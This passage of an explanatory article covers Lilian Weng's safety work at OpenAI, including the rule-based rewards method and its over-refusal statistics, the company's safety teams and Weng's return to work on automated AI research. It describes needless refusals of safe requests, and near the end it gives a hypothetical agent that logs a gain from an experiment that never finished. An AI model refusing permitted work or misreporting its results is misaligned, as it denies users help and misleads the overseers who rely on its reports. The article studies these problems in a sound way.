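Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is that statement's weight. The table shows an invented case in which a user asks for a program that steals passwords. The four statements have weights of 0.5 for an apology, 1.5 for a refusal, −1.5 for judgmental language and −3 for forbidden content.

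| Answer | Helpfulness score | Apology | Refusal | Judgmental | Forbidden | Rule-based part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| "I won't help. You should be ashamed." | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| The working program | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −2.7 | −1.2 |

On helpfulness alone, the working program wins. With the rule-based part, it comes last and the polite refusal comes first.

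A computer program finds the weights from examples with a known order. For each of about 6,700 requests, a language model wrote four answers to specification. If the request deserved a refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. For every pair in which one answer should beat the other, the program calculates a penalty:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}^{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{tot}}^{\text{better}}\right)$$

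The penalty is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. If all the weights in the invented example start at zero, the polite refusal scores 0.2 and the working program scores 1.5, so the penalty is 1 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.3. With the weights above, the refusal leads by 3.4, so the penalty is zero. The fitting program adjusts the weights to make the average penalty as small as possible. The real system had about 20 numbers to weigh for each type of response, and an ordinary laptop could fit the weights in a couple of minutes.

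### Did rule-based rewards work?

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One was trained only for helpfulness, another also on human safety rankings, and the third with rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which version produced them.

The F1 score combined precision and recall in the audit of labels. Here it combines the share of answers without forbidden content and the share of safe requests that the model does not refuse. A model that refuses everything scores zero, even if none of its answers contain forbidden content.

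| Training | No forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rule-based rewards had a higher F1 score than the one trained with human feedback, 97.1 to 91.7, entirely because it made fewer needless refusals. The human-feedback model was safer. On 790 unsafe requests from real ChatGPT conversations, it produced forbidden content about 0.2% of the time, compared with 4% for the rule-based model and 31% for a model trained only for helpfulness. A developer who cares much more about dangerous answers than about needless refusals might therefore prefer the human-feedback model.

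The high score for helpfulness training alone is also a reason to be cautious about the measure. About four-fifths of the requests in the human evaluation were safe, so models probably had few chances to give a forbidden answer. The difference between 95.8 and 97.1 is small enough to be chance, but the results on unsafe requests show a clear benefit from rule-based rewards.

The method's biggest advantage may be that it needs little human labelling. The researchers labelled only 518 answers to refine the grader's instructions. When they cut the human-feedback data to the same number, a medium-sized model scored 81.5, compared with 94.1 with rule-based rewards. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets. Adding rule-based rewards to an overcautious reward model also raised a medium-sized model's F1 score from 85.7 to 93.9.

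Mu and colleagues warned that replacing people with a grader reduces human supervision and could magnify the grader's biases. Some of their automatic tests used the same grader as the training, so its mistakes could have inflated the results, though the human evaluation showed the same pattern. They expected the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, where the rules are hard to state.

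Researchers have since extended the idea to some of those harder tasks. In training with rubrics, which spread in 2025, a language model grades answers to medical or scientific questions against a written checklist, and the grades serve as the reward. OpenAI also changed its safety training with GPT-5 in August 2025. It replaced the choice between refusing and complying with "safe completions", an approach that rewards the most helpful answer within the safety policy. A model can then explain a dangerous subject in general terms while leaving out details that would help someone cause harm.

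## How much of OpenAI's safety work did Weng lead, and how did the role end?

Weng led the safety work closest to OpenAI's products. Until at least mid-2024, other people led the work on longer-term and more extreme risks. The table draws mainly on an April 2025 article in Obsolete, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

| Team | Leader in 2024 | Main task | What became of it |
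|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | Safety of models as they are released and used | Grew to more than 80 people by November 2024 |
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Keeping AI smarter than humans under human direction | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry, until July | Testing frontier models for severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | OpenAI had spread its work over several teams by April 2025 |
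| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Advice on preparing for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 |

When Superalignment closed, OpenAI moved the team's work into its wider research efforts rather than giving it to Weng, and by the end of May co-founder John Schulman was head of Alignment Science. Weng therefore never led OpenAI's long-term alignment research, although her responsibilities grew that year.

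### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical safety decisions. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI (2024) also named five of its own experts as members: Weng, Madry, Schulman, the head of security Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The committee's first job was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards and then make recommendations to the full board.

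Weng sat on the committee for less than four months. On 16 September the company announced that the committee would become an independent body of the board, with the power to delay a model's release until it was satisfied about safety. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members, all of them directors and none of them employees: D'Angelo, Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and a new chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) reported that Altman had also left the committee.

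The change was probably not a judgement on Weng, since every staff member lost their seat. Madry had already moved to another job and Schulman had left the company. The new arrangement was also reasonable, because a committee that reviews the safety team's work is more independent without the head of that team on it. But Weng no longer had a formal role in the body that could stop a launch. The committee would hear about safety tests from company leaders and have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety teams.

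### Preparedness and the vice presidency

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry from Preparedness to research on AI reasoning. Altman wrote on X that Weng and another executive, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, were "taking over the preparedness team as part of unifying our safety work", according to Reuters. This formally gave Weng a share of the responsibility for testing for catastrophic risks, as well as for the safety of everyday use.

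Weng's share in leading the Preparedness team was probably small in practice. Researcher Tejal Patwardhan was to manage much of the team's work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*. Obsolete later named only Candela as Madry's successor and reported that Patwardhan ran the team day to day. Candela's LinkedIn profile listed "Former Head of Preparedness" as a past post.

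The move attracted attention because of its timing. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* noted that it came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators sent Altman a letter with questions about safety. The letter came too late to have caused the decision, but the same worries about OpenAI may have prompted both. OpenAI presented the change as a bigger role for Madry in research.

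An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". If that is right, Weng had a large team but little say over the company's main decisions. This is one person's opinion, however, and they did not say which period they meant.

In August Weng became vice president of research and safety, and she may have handed over the daily running of Safety Systems at about this time. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, had led the team for two years when he left in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. He would therefore have started closer to Weng's promotion than to her departure in November, though "two years" may be rounded.

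### Criticism of OpenAI's safety record

The best-known criticism of that period came from Leike, who resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his resignation and the end of Superalignment on the same day. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, but Fortune later reported that the team never got it.

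Leike's criticism covered the whole company, so it doesn't exclude Weng's team. But his own experience was in long-term research, which competed with products for computing power and attention. OpenAI needed Safety Systems' work, by contrast, to release products at all, so a company that put products first would have had good reason to fund it. The risk for such a team is that launch dates leave too little time for its checks.

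In July 2024 the Washington Post reported one such complaint, that staff had felt pressed to get GPT-4o, released that May, through a new set of tests for catastrophic harm in a single week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Preparedness, which Madry still led, was responsible for these tests, so they are not direct evidence about Safety Systems. In April 2025, after Weng had left, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not "very fair" and that OpenAI's practices were still rigorous.

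Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 were left by August 2024. AGI safety here means work on keeping future, far more capable systems from causing a catastrophe. Kokotajlo didn't think the departures were coordinated and described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also said that publishing research on the risks of AGI had become harder, and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish.

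Kokotajlo had left in April, so he presumably based the figure of 16 on what friends still there told him. He acknowledged that some former Superalignment members were doing similar work on other teams. OpenAI did not dispute the count in its reply. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Outside the company, the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought fears of AGI were overblown, so they would not see fewer people working on AGI safety as a great loss.

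The count covered AGI safety researchers, whom Goldman distinguishes from staff who worked on the safety of current models, so it did not cover Weng's team as such. But the two groups overlapped. The list of departures includes Todor Markov, who shared first authorship with Weng on the 2022 content classifier paper. Goldman also points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models, so their departure could eventually weaken product safety too.

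Safety Systems had grown to more than 80 people by November, at least five times Kokotajlo's August figure for AGI safety. The two counts come from different people and may overlap, so the ratio is rough. Still, they suggest that OpenAI was putting more people into product safety while losing many of those who worked on longer-term risks.

### Leaving OpenAI in November 2024

Weng announced her departure on X on 8 November 2024 and gave 15 November as her last day. She wrote that after "almost 7 years" she was ready to start again and do something new, according to VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*. This supports 2018 as the year she joined, since February 2018 was six years and nine months earlier.

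In her farewell note, Weng said she was very proud of everyone in Safety Systems, was confident the team would continue to do well and wished OpenAI's staff the best. She recalled the team's work on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the voice features and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Chinese profiles say she built the team from nothing. That is a fair description of the team itself, but some of its work began before the team existed, including the moderation tools from her time in Applied AI Research.

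She did not mention any dispute over safety, conflict with management or commercial pressure. *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, concludes that the public record gives no grounds for describing the exit as a protest. That seems right, although a friendly farewell is weak evidence of what someone thinks in private. Her return in 2026 makes a serious break with the company less likely.

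Other safety leaders left at around the same time, and some were much more critical. Brundage resigned in October 2024, writing that neither OpenAI "nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He said limits on what he could publish were one reason he left. By April 2025, only two of the five staff members originally on the Safety and Security Committee, Knight and Pachocki, still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

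### Safety Systems after Weng

Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked with Weng on rule-based rewards. When he left, the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment, and Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. Glaese's title, vice president of research and safety, has the same wording as one Weng held in 2024, though The Next Web calls it a newly created role.

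Besides giving safety staff an earlier say in decisions, the merger was meant to help with coordination, according to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", Gizmodo reported. Safety staff who work alongside researchers can ask for different training data or a different reward early enough to address faults that come from training, which are hard to fix just before launch.

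Chen's point about speed could equally support the critics who said safety staff would lose power to delay a product. A delay sets a company back more when release cycles are shorter, and Glaese is now responsible for both research and the teams that might ask for the delay.

The board's committee is a partial answer, since it can delay a launch regardless of whom the safety staff report to. But under the 2024 rules, company leaders brief the committee on safety tests, so it could miss a concern that they don't pass on. As Gizmodo acknowledged, there is no direct evidence that OpenAI merged the teams to release products faster.

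### Thinking Machines Lab

Weng next co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and four others, including Schulman. Most accounts date the company to February 2025, when it launched publicly, but the work must have begun earlier. *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026), published at the end of July 2026 by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, put the founding exactly 20 months before, which would be late November 2024, about two weeks after Weng left OpenAI.

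The company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in 2025, before it had a product. It later released Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, and Inkling, a model whose weights anyone can download. It has not published a list of its founders' duties, so Weng's part in either product is unclear.

Weng was the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Only Murati and Schulman remained of the original six (Ramesh, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, 2026). Two of the others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, had returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026.

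### The return to OpenAI

Reports differ by a day on when Weng left Thinking Machines, partly because of time zones. She posted her farewell letter on the evening of Monday 27 July 2026 in California, when it was already Tuesday in Beijing. Her last day was Tuesday 28 July, which *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) also gives as the date of the announcement. OpenAI confirmed on Wednesday 29 July that she was coming back.

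In the letter, Weng cited her health and said she wanted a more predictable job with a clearer scope, rather than a co-founder role. She added that she still loved AI and enjoyed reading new research.

Accounts of the new job also vary. *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, describes a team devoted to recursive self-improvement. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI described a senior team that supports work across its research, including recursive self-improvement. Both outlets attribute their descriptions to OpenAI, so they may differ only in how they summarised what the company told reporters. The speaker list for LMSYS's *SGLang Summit 2026*, a conference in San Francisco in November, gives Weng's title as "Member of Technical Staff".

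Pachocki said in March 2026 that building an automated AI researcher was OpenAI's "north star" for the next few years. According to 新智元, OpenAI set two target dates. By September 2026, it wanted an AI "research intern" that could take on a small number of specific research problems by itself. By March 2028, it wants a system of many agents that can form hypotheses, design experiments and draw conclusions without help.

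Weng had set out her view of the subject three weeks before the move, in a 4 July blog essay, *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*. The harness is the software around a model. It gives the model tools, plans and divides up its work, controls what information the model sees, stores results between sessions and evaluates them. Weng argued that improving the harness is a more realistic way to start self-improvement than having a model rewrite its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. She compared the harness to an operating system and wrote that today's AI agents are reliable because of both the model's strength and the careful engineering around it.

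Suppose an agent's job is to make training faster. It proposes a change, runs a small experiment, logs the result and reads the log before its next attempt. If it logs a gain from an experiment that never finished, the false result will mislead every later attempt. A better harness would have a separate program rerun the experiment and log only the measured result. Checks on whether an agent has done what it claims matter more as people read less of the work themselves.

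More than 1,100 people who work in AI, including Sutskever, have signed a statement asking for ways to control the pace of automated AI research, according to 虎嗅网's *翁荔回归OpenAI，英伟达押注Ilya，AI 大牛要用“AI 造AI”* (2026). They fear that AI's abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. Weng's new team has the job of speeding up OpenAI's research, whereas Safety Systems had to make sure the results were safe to release.
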